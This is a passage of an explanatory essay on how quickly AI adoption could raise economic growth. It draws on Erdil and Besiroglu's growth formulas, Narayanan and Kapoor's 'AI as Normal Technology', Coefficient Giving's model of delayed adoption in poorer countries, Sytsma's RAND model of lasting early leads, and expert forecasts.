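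*GATE* includes some delays, because building chips and other equipment faster costs more and running the AI also takes computing power. But Epoch AI solves the model as if a single benevolent planner made every investment decision in the economy, so there are no separate firms that could hesitate, copy one another or go bankrupt. Epoch AI lists this as a limitation, along with the lack of retraining periods and of regulations that keep people in certain jobs. *GATE* therefore shows what might happen if the economy used AI about as sensibly as it could, but it is not evidence that competition would produce that result.

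Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, examine nine reasons why AI might not cause explosive growth, which they define as growth of at least 30% a year. One is that automation may be too slow. They consider it "unlikely" (a probability of 10% to 33%) that slow automation alone would prevent explosive growth, and they say the same about regulation.

Part of their argument concerns how much output would rise. If a share $f$ of tasks still needs people and AI does the rest almost for free, output rises by a factor of

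$$f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

The number $\rho$ measures how well one task can replace another and is negative when most tasks are necessary. If $\rho$ is −1 and a tenth of tasks still need people, output rises 100-fold. The earlier example, in which AI made nine-tenths of a process instantaneous, gave only a tenfold gain. The other factor of ten comes from moving everyone whose task AI has taken over to the tasks that remain. This assumes they can all do those tasks and that there is enough computing power for the automated tasks.

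The largest gains also come last. If firms automate 1% of all tasks each year, again with $\rho$ at −1, output grows by 2% in the first year and still by only 4% a year halfway through. Growth passes 30% only after 92 years, when people do just 8% of the tasks. So even very slow automation could lead to explosive growth if it eventually covers every task. If people must always do the last tenth of tasks, growth never goes above 21%. Licensed professions, hospitals and government offices could therefore matter far more than their present share of the economy suggests.

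Erdil and Besiroglu think going from the first noticeable effects to full automation would take 30 to 40 years at the slowest. They base this mainly on how much computing power the hardest tasks might need. None of their nine objections is simply that firms may take decades to reorganise around AI that already works. They discuss investment delays, but those concern how quickly money turns into equipment, not how quickly people work out what to do with it.

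### How the length of the transition changes growth

Spreading the same rise in output over more years lowers the growth rate. If output rises by a factor of $F$ over $T$ years, average growth is

$$g = F^{1/T} - 1$$

A 100-fold rise averages at least 30% a year only if it takes no more than about 18 years. A 10,000-fold rise, which Erdil and Besiroglu also consider, can take up to about 35 years at that rate. The table adds an eightfold rise, which is what their formula gives when a quarter of tasks still need people and $\rho$ is −2.

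| Length of the transition | 8-fold rise | 100-fold rise | 10,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 23% a year | 58% a year | 151% a year |
| 20 years | 11% | 26% | 58% |
| 35 years | 6% | 14% | 30% |
| 50 years | 4% | 10% | 20% |
| 80 years | 3% | 6% | 12% |

If AI can raise output 100-fold, a ten-year transition would bring explosive growth, while a fifty-year transition would bring growth like China's during its decades of catching up. In that case, how fast firms adopt AI matters about as much as how capable it becomes. If output rises only eightfold, even a ten-year transition falls short of the 30% annual growth that counts as explosive.

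These are averages, so growth could exceed 30% for part of a longer transition, especially near the end. The change would be large even with slow adoption, since no country has ever sustained growth of 12% a year for 80 years. The least certain number is the size of the rise, which comes from models that economists have never been able to test on anything similar.

Published forecasts differ widely. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* contrasts Aschenbrenner, who suggested in 2024 that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of this decade, with Goldman Sachs, which estimated that widespread adoption could add 7% to world output over ten years, or about 0.7% a year. A scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which full automation takes 20 years, falls between the two.

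### AI as normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. They also count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term doesn't mean AI is unimportant.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages. *Invention* produces new AI methods, such as large language models, and *innovation* turns those methods into products. *Adoption* and *diffusion* follow, with roughly their usual meanings. Diffusion may require new kinds of organisation, new social norms and new laws. Each stage has its own speed limit, so a sudden leap in invention wouldn't cause a sudden leap in output. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument holds however fast AI methods improve.

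In their view, innovation is slow when mistakes have serious consequences. A program can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because each round of learning had to happen on real roads, at a safe scale. Much of what an organisation knows is also unwritten, so AI developers may have to learn it separately in each industry, and sometimes in each company.

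Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child abuse. Most still relied on simple statistical methods that were decades old. This is good evidence of slow adoption where errors do serious harm, but many of the users are courts and public agencies, which have no competitors. They also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, though it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown a lot since then.

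Competition can push companies to deploy AI carelessly. American meatpackers, mine owners and steamboat operators all cut corners on safety when other people bore the cost, until regulation made the companies pay. With self-driving cars, though, the careless companies did worse. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber sold its self-driving unit. So few companies can't show that caution was the reason, but they do show that a company can lose its business by rushing to keep up with a rival. In social media, by contrast, TikTok's success put pressure on its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond to possible harms that were hard to trace to any one company.

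Narayanan and Kapoor see little sign of a similar race between countries. The United States and China were competing to develop AI, but neither had rushed to adopt it recklessly. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with nuclear power, where accidents mostly harm the country that has them and public opposition held the technology back in many places. Erdil and Besiroglu expect AI to bring such large economic and military advantages that they prefer the comparison with nuclear weapons, which spread despite attempts to control them. Which comparison is better probably depends on the use. A hospital's diagnostic system is more like a power station than a weapon, but the pressure to keep up may be strongest in military AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor leave out of their analysis.

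Erdil and Besiroglu also note that Britain banned the export of textile machinery in the late eighteenth century, and that smugglers took machines and plans abroad anyway. Yet cotton-spinning machines took more than a century to reach the average country, so evading regulation doesn't guarantee that a valuable technology will spread quickly.

The *AI 2027* team replied to the essay in 2025 that people were already using chatbots for medical and legal work without waiting for their institutions to approve. This is a fair point about individuals, but hospitals don't reorganise just because doctors privately consult chatbots. The more serious objection is that the essay's speed limits apply to people, and AI that could run companies, write its own software and direct robots might go through the four stages without much human help. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that people will and should remain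 in control, and that poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. This may be right for a long time, but it is a prediction about how reliable AI will become, and evidence from past technologies can't settle it.

### Countries that adopt later

Poorer countries may fall further behind if AI greatly speeds up growth in rich ones. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), models what happens if poorer countries follow the same path after a delay. In its main scenario, automation in the leading economies follows an S-curve for 15 years, their growth rises to 18% a year, and poorer countries follow ten years behind.

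A fixed adoption lag creates a larger income gap when growth is faster. If two countries follow the same path ten years apart, the leader is about 22% richer when growth is 2% a year and about five times as rich when it is 18%. Coefficient Giving accordingly finds that after 25 years, average income in developing countries would be about a fifth of what it would have been with immediate adoption. These countries would still be much richer than they are now.

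The model gives a reason for the lag that has nothing to do with ignorance or bad management. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to run. It saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but loses $48,000 if it replaces one in Malawi who earns $2,000. Cheap labour delayed the tractor in America for the same reason. If the cost of machines halves every $h$ years, and machines are $c$ times as expensive relative to labour in the poorer country, the lag is

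$$D = h \log_2 c$$

If $h$ is three years and $c$ is 10, the lag is about ten years. Competition wouldn't shorten it, because until the lag ends, a local firm with robots would have higher costs than one without.

Coefficient Giving based its ten-year lag partly on Comin and Mestieri's estimates for computers, mobile phones and the internet. The most recent of those estimates are probably too short. The 15-year transition is a midpoint between optimistic and pessimistic forecasts. The scenario also assumes that robots learn to do most physical work. If AI automated only office work, poorer countries could specialise in the physical work that remained, and the gap would matter much less.

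One critic objected that poorer countries might never fully adopt the technology. Many still haven't fully adopted electricity, and those that caught up with the leaders often started by using low wages to win export orders, an advantage that robots might take away. Coefficient Giving largely accepts this and says its assumption is probably too optimistic.

### When an early lead lasts

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND study, asks when one economy's early lead in AI would become permanent. The study models two economies with gaps between them in the quality of their AI, $x$, and in how widely they use it, $z$. Once the initial head start is over, and if neither is short of hardware, the gaps change as follows:

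$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \lambda_x x + \beta z \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

A negative $\lambda$ means the follower catches up by copying and learning. $\beta$ measures how strongly wide use improves the technology, for instance by producing data, and $\rho$ here measures how strongly better technology encourages wider use. If both $\lambda$s are negative, the gaps close when $\lambda_x\lambda_z$ is greater than $\beta\rho$. With both $\lambda$s at −0.2, the gaps close if $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1 and grow if they are both 0.3.

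Adoption can therefore make a lead permanent even if AI doesn't improve itself, but it rarely produced a very large gap. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different parameter values. In 96% of those where the leader became 100 times as rich within 20 years, $\lambda_x$ was positive, meaning that better AI sped up its own improvement. In most of the others, the leader got ahead by spending its extra income on hardware. Adoption was the main cause in only two of more than 2,000 simulations.

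Only about 20% of the simulations ended with the follower catching up. This share depends heavily on the range of values Sytsma allowed, so it shouldn't be read as a probability. He drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about five-eighths of the simulations had self-improving AI from the start, and in those the gap always grows. He also based how fast followers catch up in using AI partly on smartphones, which went from 10% to 50% of users in four years. Firms have usually needed longer than that to change how they work. If followers catch up more slowly, early leads last longer, so the study may overstate followers' prospects in this respect.

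### What forecasters expect

Few surveys ask experts directly how fast firms will adopt AI. A large 2023 survey of AI researchers instead told respondents to consider whether automation was feasible and to ignore adoption. The median respondent expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2047, but full automation of labour only by 2116. Sarma and colleagues interpret the second date as including time for economic deployment, but the 69-year gap more likely shows how much answers depend on wording, since one question was about tasks and the other about occupations.

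In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a forecast from the panel of AI experts it regularly surveys. The median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. If the ratio of assisted to unassisted hours kept growing at that pace, AI would assist with half of all working hours in about 2035. That would be roughly 13 years after the release of ChatGPT, which is moderate rather than rapid. This estimate also counts hours that AI assists, which is a weaker test of adoption than output that depends on AI.

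The institute has also asked about growth under rapid AI progress. Coefficient Giving reported in August 2026 that AI experts forecast growth of roughly 5% a year in 2050 in this scenario, and that economists and expert forecasters expected less. It attributes the gap between the AI experts' forecast and its own figure of 18% largely to regulation and other frictions, which the experts took into account. The AI experts' forecast is about a quarter of the growth that Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires.
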